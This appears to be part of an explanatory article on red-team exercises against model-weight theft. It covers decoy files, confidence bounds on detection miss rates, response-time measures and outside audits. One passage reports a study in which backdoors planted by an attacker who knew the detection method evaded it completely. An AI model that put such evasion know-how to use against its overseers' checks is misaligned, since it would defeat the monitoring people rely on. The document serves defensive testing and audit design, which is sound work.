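| Wednesday, 4 p.m. | The head of product wants to release the offline copy because its signature is valid. An engineer points out that the build service can request signatures. | Should the developer release, delay or use the fallback model? | The approver delays the release. Within an hour, staff load the offline copy on a clean server and check it against a hash that the intruder couldn't reach. |

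There is a likely mistake at each development. On Tuesday morning, an engineer may download the file again and overwrite the evidence. Two hours later, the team may revoke only the build service's account and leave the other credentials on that machine working. By Wednesday, everybody is looking for tampering and may overlook the theft. That afternoon, a tired team may use the valid signature as an excuse to keep to the schedule.

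Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the alarms work, because the facilitator announced each development. It also wouldn't show that anyone could figure out what the changed file does.

In some runs, the facilitator should give the mismatch an innocent cause, such as an unrecorded change of number format. If every exercise ends in an attack, the participants never practise closing a false alarm. CoSAI recommends a review afterwards that assigns no blame and gives each corrective action an owner and a deadline. The team should then repeat whatever it failed, since agreeing on a fix doesn't show that it works.

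### What a run of successes shows

If a red team tries to copy the decoy ten times and the defenders detect every attempt, the defenders' true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With that miss rate, they would have about a 5% chance of detecting ten attempts in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). After n detections without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

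| Independent trials without a miss | Highest miss rate still consistent with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss makes a large difference. With nine detections in ten trials, the limit rises to 39%.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten attempts on the same morning, by the same route and against the same shift, are closer to one trial than to ten. At one simulated theft a month, reaching 59 trials would take nearly five years. The developer can test the alarm itself much more often by having a program read a decoy file at a random time each day, and use the monthly exercises to test whether people respond to the alarm.

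More trials don't help if the real attacker behaves differently from the simulated one. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for finding a backdoor's trigger in a model's weights without running the model. The researchers fixed the method's rules before building the test backdoors, to avoid tuning it to the test. It found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in small models, though with so few trials its true miss rate could still be as high as about 19%. When they then simulated an attacker who knew how the method worked and planted 16 backdoors to evade it, the method found none of them.

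The 19% limit was correct for ordinary backdoors but not for those designed to evade the method. A developer should therefore tell some of its red teams exactly how the defences work and report those teams' results separately.

### Measuring the response

josephtlucas concluded from CISA's exercise that organisations should assume that attackers will get in and reduce the time they take to detect, contain and recover. Those times are comparable between exercises only if everyone starts and stops the clock at the same points.

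| Measure | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the red team's first read of a decoy file until a person opens the alarm |
| Time to revoke access | From then until the red team's last credential and last open session stop working |
| Time to restore | From the order to roll back until the restored model passes its signature check and a fixed set of test questions |
| Share of copies accounted for | Copies whose location, owner and hash the team confirms, divided by all the copies known to the referee |

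The red team should keep trying its credentials after the defenders report that they have revoked them.

Counting how often defenders stop the copying before a tenth of the model has gone is more useful than averaging their response times, because averages can hide the most important result. Suppose the defenders took 10, 12, 15 and 20 minutes to stop the copying in four simulated thefts, and nine hours in a fifth. The median is 15 minutes and the mean is about two hours, but in nine hours at 1 Gbit/s, a thief could copy the example model four times. Copying a tenth of the model at that speed takes about 13 minutes, so the defenders stopped the copying in time in only two of the five thefts.

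The share of copies the team finds is hard to measure because nobody knows how many are missing from the inventory. The referee can estimate it by hiding decoys. Suppose the inventory lists 60 copies and the referee secretly plants ten unlisted decoys. If the team confirms 57 of the listed copies and finds seven of the decoys, it has accounted for 64 of 70, or 91%. The decoy result is more informative than the combined figure, since it suggests that the team might miss about three in ten of the real copies that nobody listed. Such copies are easy to miss, as when OpenAI overlooked a running checkpoint in July 2026.

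### Outside audits

An organisation that designs and grades its own exercises may make them too easy. Illinois' SB 315 provides for outside audits of AI developers from 2028. These audits will be much more useful for incident response if the auditors test the response rather than only read the plan.

An auditor who only reads documents can confirm that the plan names an incident commander, lists deputies and requires regular restore tests, but can't tell whether a deputy would answer the phone at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. A developer could pass this kind of audit without ever having loaded a backup.

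A few practical tests, each taking less than a day, would add a lot. The auditor could choose one of the twenty checkpoints and ask the staff to restore it, or name a date and an account and ask which checkpoints that account read that day. With the referee's help, the auditor could also have someone copy a decoy at the weekend. The developer shouldn't choose the checkpoint or the time.

Using decoys and test servers avoids most of the disruption that developers may object to in unannounced tests. Developers may also object that detailed findings would help attackers, which is a good reason to keep some findings private. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results of government exercises and sharing only anonymised lessons with other companies. For an ordinary audit, the auditor could probably publish the number of trials and failures safely if it kept the routes secret. The public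 would learn much more from those numbers than from a statement that the developer has a plan.

Auditors don't yet have an agreed method. Gekker and colleagues rank protocols for assessing AI companies and their systems seventh for importance. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* states that the field lacks common tools for assessment and incident response. Two auditors could therefore choose different tests and give the same developer different grades.

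The safety frameworks that large developers must publish in California and New York may give auditors firmer commitments to check. If a developer promises in its framework to simulate four thefts a year, an auditor can ask for the records of all four. The auditor will need those records anyway, since three passes in the audit's own tests would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. If the records contain no failures, the auditor should check how difficult the exercises were and run a harder one.
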